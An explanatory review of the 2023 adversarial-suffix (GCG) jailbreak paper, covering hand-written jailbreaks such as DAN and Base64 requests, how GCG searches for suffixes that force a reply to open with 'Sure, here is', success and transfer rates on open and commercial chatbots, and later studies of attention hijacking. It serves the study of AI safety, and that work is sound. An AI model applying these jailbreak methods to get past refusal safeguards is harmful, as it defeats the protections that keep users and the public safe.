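# The 2023 adversarial-suffix jailbreak paper and its influence on AI safety work

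## What was known about breaking chatbot safeguards before July 2023?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023), which described a way to find jailbreaks automatically. A program searches for an "adversarial suffix", a string of text, often gibberish, that a user adds after a harmful request. The researchers ran the search on small, freely available models, and the suffixes it found also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and, far less often, Claude.

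People had been writing jailbreak prompts by hand since ChatGPT came out. Researchers had been using algorithms to fool image classifiers for about ten years, but these methods had proved hard to apply to chatbots, partly because of how chatbots process text.

### How a chatbot answers, and how it learns to refuse

The software behind a chatbot is a large language model, a mathematical function from text to probabilities. It takes text in as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For any sequence of tokens it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Barack", nearly all of the probability goes to "Obama". The chatbot picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

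p(reply | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Each factor depends on everything before it, including the reply's own opening words. Several kinds of jailbreak rely on this.

A model that has only learned to continue internet text makes a poor assistant. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a model tends not to follow instructions, because few web pages pair an instruction with its answer, and that it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in its data. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on more selective material. In instruction tuning, that material is tasks paired with instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and training shifts it towards the kind they prefer. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the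 model to decline harmful requests. Zou and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it has had refusal training, a much narrower use of the word than is common in AI safety.

All of this training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from what the developer wants, and computes its gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Anyone who has the weights can compute a gradient for the input instead. For a photograph, this gives one number per pixel, showing which way to change that pixel and how much the change would affect the loss. Security researchers call having the weights white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs.

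### A decade of fooling image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this calculation to fool programs that label pictures. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choosing. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet, a well-known network, labelled one set of altered photographs "ostrich".

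The changes caused far more errors than random noise did. In one experiment on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers right, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none right. Many altered images also fooled networks other than the one Szegedy and colleagues had used to make them, even networks trained on entirely different pictures. This effect, called transfer, varied widely. Across pairs of different networks, the error rate on adversarial examples made using the other network ranged from 2% to 87%.

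Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that fits in a few lines. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Shift every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the sum moves by εmn. The shift to any one pixel can be too small to see, but a picture has a great many pixels and the effects add up. The argument leads directly to an attack:

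change to the image = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image. A single gradient calculation is enough. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network mistakes a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon.

The natural remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that classified handwritten digits, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still 81% confident, on average, in its remaining mistakes.

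Researchers then proposed many other defences, and most of them failed. Much of the trouble lay in the testing, because a defence has to survive attacks that nobody has invented yet, and tests against existing attacks cannot show that it will. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and got round seven of them. The recurring flaw was that a defence disrupted the gradients that standard attacks rely on without eliminating the adversarial examples themselves. Researchers responded by using adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke another thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests.

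Some methods did give real protection, but Zou and colleagues observe that almost nobody uses them, because they are slow, make the network worse at ordinary images and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still considered the problem largely unsolved, even when attackers can make only small changes. This difficulty was a bad sign for chatbots, whose attackers do not have to keep their changes small.

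### Jailbreaks written by hand

Users wrote the first chatbot jailbreaks in plain language, without using gradients, and shared them on social media. Carlini and colleagues recount an early trick in which the user posed as a researcher who needed samples of what a chatbot should never say. The famous "DAN" prompt gave ChatGPT a dense set of rules for playing a character of that name. By April 2023, the website jailbreakchat.com was ranking such prompts by votes.

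Developers responded with more training, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Shortly before the suffix paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested how much protection this training gave and proposed two reasons why jailbreaks still worked.

Wei and colleagues called one way that safeguards fail "competing objectives". A chatbot is trained to produce plausible text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. For example, a user can make a harmful request and ask for the reply to begin with a cheerful acceptance. The model follows that instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal then becomes unlikely, since text on the internet rarely follows an acceptance with a refusal. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests when given a prompt of this type. To check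 that the wording mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced the acceptance with "Hello!", and the figure fell to 6%.

Their other reason was mismatched generalization. A model learns skills from a vast range of text, but refusal training covers a much smaller range, so the model can handle some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, a scheme that encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might well make it worse, since refusal training would have to cover each new skill.

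Attacks that combined tricks worked best. One combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% when the requests were made plainly. For every request, at least one attack in the collection worked on each model. On a further 317 requests, trying three attacks was enough to succeed on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. These figures count any on-topic answer, even if it was inaccurate or useless, so they are a better measure of how often the models failed to refuse than of how dangerous their answers were.

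The explanation rests on indirect evidence, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' models or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two reasons as a prominent hypothesis about something researchers do not understand well.

A person has to think of each hand-written jailbreak, and once it circulates, the developer can train the model against it. Claude v1.3 already refused all role-play prompts, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. The other attacks still worked, but each had taken human ingenuity to devise. A program that produced new jailbreaks on demand would remove that limit.

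### Why text resisted automatic search

An attacker can alter an image by computing the gradient and moving every pixel a little way along it. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, but the model turns each one into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient there. However, a user can type only real tokens, and following the gradient generally leads to a point between them. Reaching a real token takes a long jump, and a gradient is reliable only for short steps. The attacker also can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and each test requires running the model. Rando and colleagues describe searches of this kind as extremely inefficient and close to random.

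Researchers had nonetheless been working on the problem since 2017. One approach used the gradient as a rough guide to which swaps were worth making. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) fooled a classifier of news stories by changing individual characters, using a single gradient calculation to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to build short strings that push a model towards one chosen output whatever text they are added to. Their paper calls the strings "universal" for this reason, whereas the 2023 paper uses the word to mean that one suffix works for many different harmful requests. When a model had to recognize that one sentence follows from another, adding a single word could cut its accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. A trigger built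 on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also made a larger version produce racist text.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for finding prompts that bring out what a model already knows, and was not intended as an attack. The method uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. GCG, the search algorithm of the July 2023 paper, is a modest extension of it. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which searches for a prompt and its output together, one token at a time, and averages gradients from several random tokens to get a steadier estimate. ARCA found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic statements about celebrities.

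Other researchers searched over continuous numbers and then converted the result into text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which gives each position in the text a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The search adjusts those probabilities smoothly and then draws tokens from them. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) presented PEZ, which adjusts a continuous embedding but computes each gradient at the nearest real token. They used it mainly to find prompts for image generators.

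Some of these methods worked well against the models they were designed to attack. GBDA, for example, cut one news classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 2.5%. But their targets were mostly classifiers and plain language models, which had not been trained to refuse requests.

### The June 2023 test on aligned models

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried ARCA and GBDA on a model that did have such training: Vicuna, an open chatbot built from Meta's LLaMA. (Carlini and Nasr are also listed on the July paper as it now circulates.) The attacker could alter up to 30 tokens of the user's message and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic word or short phrase. This was harder than most earlier experiments because chat software adds its own marker after the user's message, so the attacker never controls the last tokens before the reply.

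When the altered tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had refusal training. On Vicuna, it succeeded 8% of the time. GBDA's success rates were 16% on GPT-2, 10% on LLaMA and 1% on Vicuna.

Knowing the history of image defences, Carlini and colleagues suspected that refusal training appeared to work only because the attacks were weak. They tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, then checked whether each attack could find any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 31% and 10%. Brute force took so much computation that the test was limited to GPT-2, and the target words were harmless. Even so, the attacks usually missed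 solutions known to exist on an easy model, so their failure on a harder model was weak evidence that no solution existed there.

Carlini and colleagues also had evidence that Vicuna-style chatbots could fail. Some chatbots accept pictures, which the software converts into the same sort of embeddings the model uses for tokens. An attacker can change pixel values in small steps, so the older image attacks apply. They used these attacks on several open models of this type, including LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, and got toxic output every time. However, an altered picture can produce embeddings that match no token in the vocabulary, so this success did not prove that any typed string would do the same. They conjectured that a better search method might draw harmful output from an aligned model with text alone.

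## How does the attack find a suffix that works?

A month after Carlini and colleagues' test, Zou and colleagues published a better search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). They searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply with agreement, improving the suffix one token at a time and training it on many requests and several models at once. Similar forms of all three techniques had appeared before, and Zou and colleagues credit their success to combining them.

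### A reply that begins with agreement

Chat software puts the developer's general instructions before a user's request and adds a marker after the request to open the chatbot's turn. The suffix goes between the request and the marker. It starts as a row of exclamation marks and is the only part of the text that the search changes.

The search compares suffixes using a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply with agreement. If the request were for a cake recipe, the target opening would be "Sure, here is a cake recipe". Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening, rather than a full harmful answer, because most requests have many possible answers and the model may be more inclined to give one that the attacker did not write. A full answer would also fit only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work for many.

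The target repeats the request to keep the model's response on topic. If the target were just "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that makes the model say "Sure" and then tell a joke instead of answering the question.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target opening:

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

Here x is the whole input, made up of the developer's instructions, the request, the suffix and the marker. The target opening is t, and p(t | x) is the probability that the model's reply to x begins with exactly those tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin that way. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. Because the probability of a sequence is a product, its logarithm is a sum, with one term for each target token t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

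L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − log p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) − …

The search objective covers only the opening of the reply, in which the model agrees to the request. The attack relies on the model continuing from there, as Wei and colleagues had found models often did with hand-written prompts.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, later offered the explanation that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In their tests, a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore become much safer just by learning a few opening words. Training does little to make it learn more, because people rarely write example replies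 that start to help and then refuse.

Qi and colleagues also compared how chat models and the same models before chat training predicted each token of prewritten harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%. The experiments covered only small versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, but the results fit what the suffix attack does.

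### One step of the search

GCG uses the gradient to decide which token swaps are worth trying, then tries some of them.

Computing a gradient requires continuous values, so the program represents the token at each position in the suffix as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0s elsewhere. It can then calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in any entry. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, the slides for a talk about the paper, Wang, Zou and colleagues describe this as the effect of replacing a position with "a little bit of" each possible token. A real swap replaces the whole token, so GCG uses the estimate only to rank candidates.

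With the settings in the paper, one step goes as follows:

1. The program calculates the gradient at all 20 positions of the suffix.
2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens whose gradient values promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. It makes 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's shortlist.
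4. It runs the model on all 512 copies, calculates the exact loss for each and keeps the copy with the lowest.

The next step starts from that copy. The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best option it has just tested, without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. In the paper's description, the program adopts the best copy even if its loss is higher than that of the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

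The gradient greatly reduces the number of swaps the program has to test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists cut this to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the program tests 512 of them at each step, or 256,000 over 500 steps. Testing every possible swap at each step would take 1,250 times as many tests.

An invented example shows one step. Suppose the request is "Write a poem about rain", the target opening is "Sure, here is a poem about rain", and the suffix is currently the two tokens "moss moss". The vocabulary has five tokens: moss, lamp, kindly, seven and begin. The program shortlists two replacement tokens for each position and tests three of the four resulting swaps.

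| Suffix | Gradient's estimate of the change in loss | Exact loss | Probability of the target opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| moss moss (current) | – | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| kindly moss | −2.1 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| begin moss | −1.6 | not tested | – |
| moss seven | −1.9 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| moss begin | −1.2 | 3.0 | 5.0% |

The gradient ranked "kindly moss" first, but that suffix made the target reply less likely. The best of the three was "moss begin", which the gradient had ranked last. The program keeps that suffix and calculates new gradients from it. After many such steps, a target reply that was very unlikely at first can become the most likely one.

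GCG extends AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues, and differs from it in one respect. At each step, AutoPrompt fixes a single position in advance and tests only tokens shortlisted for that position, while GCG considers replacements across the whole suffix. In the example, an AutoPrompt step that had fixed on the first position could not have found "moss begin". With the paper's settings, AutoPrompt has 256 candidates at each step and GCG has 5,120. Both run the model equally often, so the wider choice adds almost no computation. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor and its effect surprisingly large.

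### Training one suffix on many requests

A suffix that works for one request may depend on that request's wording. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues trained it on 25 requests together. Each request has its own target opening and its own loss, and the search tries to reduce the total:

total loss = L₁(request 1 + suffix) + L₂(request 2 + suffix) + … + L₂₅(request 25 + suffix)

The program limits the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients up in the same way to make its shortlists. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all 25.

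The same sum can include losses from several models. The gradients are easy to add if the models divide text into the same tokens, because each entry then refers to the same token in every model. To find suffixes that would transfer to other models, Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna and, for one suffix, also two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried these suffixes on commercial chatbots.

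Training on many requests takes a lot of computation, because the program has to test every candidate suffix on each request it has added so far. If all 25 requests were included for 500 steps, the 256,000 tests for one request would become 6.4 million for a single model.

The suffixes look mostly like gibberish, but some contain readable fragments. One included what amounts to an instruction to start the reply with "Sure". The search started from exclamation marks and used no examples of human jailbreaks, yet it produced something close to a trick that people had already found by hand. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments appeared more often when they trained on more requests and models.

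### How well it worked on open models

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench to measure success. The first part is 500 harmful strings, including threats and false claims, with an average length of 16 tokens. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the string exactly. The second part is 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, then generated the rest by repeatedly showing five examples to a chatbot without refusal training and asking it for ten more.

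*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* compares GCG with AutoPrompt and with GBDA and PEZ, the two methods that search over continuous numbers. It tests them on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two models with open weights, about 7 billion each. Each method optimized 20 tokens over 500 steps. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | One suffix per request | Shared suffix, 25 training requests | Shared suffix, 100 unseen requests |
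|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on unseen requests, so an attacker who aimed for agreement and trained on many requests did not need GCG's new search. Doing those two things was not enough by itself, since GBDA and PEZ did both and hardly ever worked. Vicuna was also an easy target. *HarmBench* (2024), a later comparison of many attacks, found that the 7B version complied with 26.8% of harmful requests without any attack, while Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none.

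GCG's advantage appears on Llama 2, where its shared suffix worked on 84% of unseen requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. But each figure comes from a single suffix, and suffixes from the same search can differ greatly in strength, so another run might have given a different gap. Luck might also explain why GCG's shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than the suffixes it made for individual requests, which worked 56% of the time. The results for exact strings are better evidence that GCG is the stronger search, because they come from 100 separate searches per method and model. GCG succeeded in 88% of these searches on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

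*HarmBench*, whose authors include Zou and Wang, used a different set of requests and reported much lower success rates on Llama 2. GCG succeeded on 43.9% of requests when it made a separate suffix for each one and 21.7% when it used a shared suffix. It still beat AutoPrompt, which succeeded on 7.3% with a separate suffix for each request. On Vicuna, both versions of GCG stayed at about 90%.

Success rates also depend on how researchers grade the replies. Many studies of GCG count any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success, even if the model rambles or changes the subject and so doesn't help the attacker. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) graded the same attacks this way and then by asking GPT-4o whether each reply was harmful. With GPT-4o as the grader, the success rate fell from 93.3% to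 62.6% on a small Qwen model from Alibaba and from 68.7% to 39.9% on a small Llama model.

### What a suffix does inside the model

The search rewards a suffix only for making the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, but the resulting suffix can also work on other requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open chatbot from Google. They ran the search 300 times, each time on one request, and added suffixes from intermediate steps. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They call this percentage a suffix's universality.

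Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. The model processes text in layers, and in each layer a list of numbers represents each token. Attention updates that list with information from earlier tokens, weighting some much more heavily than others. The last tokens before the reply mark the start of the chatbot's turn. How the reply starts depends heavily on the information that attention has added to those tokens from the request and the suffix.

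When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the marker to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. They then repeated the test with the agreeing opening already written into the reply, so the suffix didn't have to produce it. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks, so getting the model to say "Sure" is only part of what a suffix does.

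They also ran the test in reverse. They paired 300 failed attempts with successful ones for the same requests, then copied attention's contribution to the marker from each successful attempt into the failed one. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded, even though the prompt's text had not changed.

To measure a suffix's influence on the marker, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the marker's last token into the contributions from each part of the prompt. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request's contribution fell almost to zero. They call this effect hijacking.

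Suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation between rankings by strength and by number of requests was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, it was 0.62. The pattern also held among attempts the model refused, so it was not simply a by-product of success. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

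The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the amount of hijacking. When they rewarded hijacking during the search, the average suffix worked on more requests. When they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links between the user's message and the marker, success on a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B and from 60% to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. The models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points. The searches that produced these suffixes did not include the defence, so the result does not show that the defence would withstand an attack adapted to it.

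Other work suggests why a model would stop refusing when it loses track of the request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared the average internal states of open chatbots on harmful and harmless requests. The difference is a pattern called the refusal direction. Removing this pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

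The same paper tested one suffix on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. The suffix reduced the refusal pattern on harmful requests to about the level seen on harmless ones, while random text of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the pattern shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Earlier work led by Zou had found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if the model still represents the request as harmful but this no longer leads it to refuse.

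A single suffix is weak evidence, but Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea with 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, to predict when a suffix made for one request would work on another. On three of the models, the best predictor was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal state away from the refusal direction. On the fourth, Vicuna-13B, how strongly the request triggered the refusal pattern without the suffix mattered more. Whether the two requests had similar meanings made little difference.

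These experiments on suffixes all used small models, and larger ones may respond differently. Most of the attention study concerns a model with 2 billion weights. The largest model in that study had 8 billion, and the largest that Ball and colleagues used had 13 billion. When Tan and colleagues attacked an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, GCG succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench requests. Model size may not explain the low rate, because they allowed each search about 20,000 tests, against 256,000 in the original paper, and the smaller models they compared it with came from other companies. *HarmBench* compared different sizes of the same model. GCG did worse on the 70B version of Llama 2 than on the 7B version, but slightly better on Vicuna-13B than on Vicuna-7B.

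The attention tests also require a model's weights, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Bard and Claude had not released. Hijacking is a well-supported explanation of how GCG suffixes work on small open models, but these experiments cannot show whether the suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots did so for the same reason.

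## How often did the suffixes work on other models, and have those results held up?

Zou and colleagues tested transfer to commercial chatbots with three suffixes, two from separate runs on Vicuna and one from a run on both Vicuna and Guanaco. They used 388 requests that had not been used to train the suffixes. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and PaLM-2, the Google model behind Bard. "Claude 1" here means Claude Instant 1, a smaller and cheaper model than the main Claude of the time.

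### What the 2023 test found

The table shows the share of the 388 requests on which each model complied.

| Input | Suffix made on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | – | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, asking for a reply that starts "Sure, here's" | – | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
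| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes works | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. The 46.9% in the last row comes from an "ensemble", which tries the three short suffixes and the long one in turn and counts a success if any of them works. An attacker can easily try four suffixes, so the ensemble is a reasonable measure of how exposed a chatbot was, but not of how often one suffix works. GPT-4 also complied with 8.0% of the requests without any attack, so the suffixes do not account for the whole 46.9%.

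Joining the suffixes together made the attack succeed much more often on GPT-3.5 but less often on GPT-4. GPT-4 often responded to the long string with a request for clarification instead of an answer.

The PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the others. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time and took one reply per prompt. They let PaLM-2's replies vary, because this produced more harmful ones, and counted a success if any of eight replies to a prompt complied. The ensemble therefore gave PaLM-2 up to 32 chances to comply with each request. The success rate for a single reply could have been much lower. If every request were equally vulnerable and the replies were independent, a rate of about 5% per reply would produce the table's 36.1% over eight replies. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole result, since PaLM-2 complied with none of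 the requests without a suffix, assuming that the researchers sampled the baselines in the same way.

Together, the four suffixes worked on Claude 2 for only eight of 388 requests (2.1%). The paper does show a screenshot of Claude 2 giving a harmful answer, but the researchers had first drawn the chatbot into a word game they had devised, then sent the request and the suffix. The text explains this, though the screenshot alone gives the impression that the suffix was enough.

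Zou and colleagues suggest that a content filter may have lowered their success rate on Claude. But they noticed the filter only in the chat interface, not in the API, which other software uses to query the model. The test fixed settings that chat users cannot normally change, so it probably ran through the API. If so, the filter does not explain the 2.1% success rate.

Human effort also helped on GPT-3.5. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and nearly all of them then worked. The figures in the table don't include these reworded requests.

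The paper's prose gives different figures from its table. An overview of the results reports success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table lists 86.6% and 46.9%. A later passage says the attack worked on over 50% of requests with models such as GPT-4, and in the introduction Zou and colleagues report success rates of "up to 84%" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overview also attributes its figures to suffixes made on the two Vicuna models, but in the table the Vicuna suffixes alone have much lower success rates. The paper does not explain these discrepancies. The difference between the overview and the table is trivial for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it determines whether the attack worked on more or less than half of the requests. The table is the better source because it states how the researchers obtained each number.

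The suffixes often did better on other open models, with success rates close to 100% on several that were not used in the search. ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model, was much more resistant. The near-perfect result on Pythia-12B is little evidence that the suffixes worked, since the model complied just as often when the prompt only asked it to start with "Sure, here's".

These figures may understate what the method could do. The researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, but in the run that used four models, success on commercial chatbots peaked about halfway through. Later steps made the suffix slightly more effective on the four training models but less effective on the chatbots.

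### A wider test on open models

Zou and colleagues believed they were the first to demonstrate reliable transfer of automatically generated jailbreaks across a wide range of models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) challenged the claim that transfer was reliable in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Their title uses "triggers" to mean adversarial suffixes and "universal" to mean working across many models, whereas the 2023 paper used "universal" to mean working across many requests.

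Meade and colleagues made suffixes on the same combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had used, plus Vicuna-7B alone. They made three suffixes for each combination, to see how much the results varied, and tried them on 13 open models. They changed several other things as well:

- They replaced the check for stock refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies replies as harmful or harmless.
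- They used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests that other researchers had picked for variety, because the full set is repetitive. Twenty-five of its requests contain the word "bomb".
- They reported how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies, rather than the rate itself. This removes the requests that a model would have answered anyway.
- They included open models whose safety training used preference optimization, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one form of it. Vicuna and Guanaco had only learned to imitate example replies.

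The suffixes raised the rate of harmful replies on some models in the second group, including MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but failed on another, OpenChat-3.5. They almost never worked on the models with preference optimization. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Google's Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, a model from Berkeley. The test favored the attack because it used the same 25 requests that were used to train the suffixes.

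Meade and colleagues also tested whether suffixes made on more resistant models would be stronger. They ran the search on each of six models trained with preference optimization and on three pairs of them, but none of the resulting suffixes transferred consistently. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. The search often failed to jailbreak even the model it was run on, so the failure to transfer is unsurprising in those cases. For example, suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points.

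The searches also varied a great deal from run to run. Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat and counted successes the same way. Their three suffixes worked on an average of 38% of unseen requests, and the best one worked on 60%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% from a single suffix. The results of a test with only three suffixes, like the 2023 transfer test, can therefore differ considerably by chance.

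The suffixes were universal, in the 2023 paper's sense, on models that had learned by imitation. A suffix that worked on the 25 training requests usually worked on new ones too, including requests for hate speech, which the training set did not cover.

### Do the two papers contradict each other?

Meade and colleagues write that their results "are not contradictory" to those of Zou and colleagues, but a few pages later they call the same results concrete evidence "refuting previous claims about reliable universal transfer". Both statements can be true if the first is about the data and the second is about the conclusion drawn from it, but the first needs to be checked for each model.

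The transfer result holds up well for open models. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original transfer test with the 388 requests and the original way of counting successes. Their rates on four open models were close to those in the 2023 paper, and slightly higher on two of them. Most of the models that resisted the suffixes did not exist in July 2023, so the original data do not cover them.

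The later success rate of zero on Llama 2 is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper. The abstract lists Llama 2 among the models that the transferred suffixes broke, and the paper prints one harmful reply from it. The paper gives no success rate on Llama 2 for suffixes made on other models, so the later result doesn't contradict a reported figure, but anyone who read the abstract would have expected a rate above zero.

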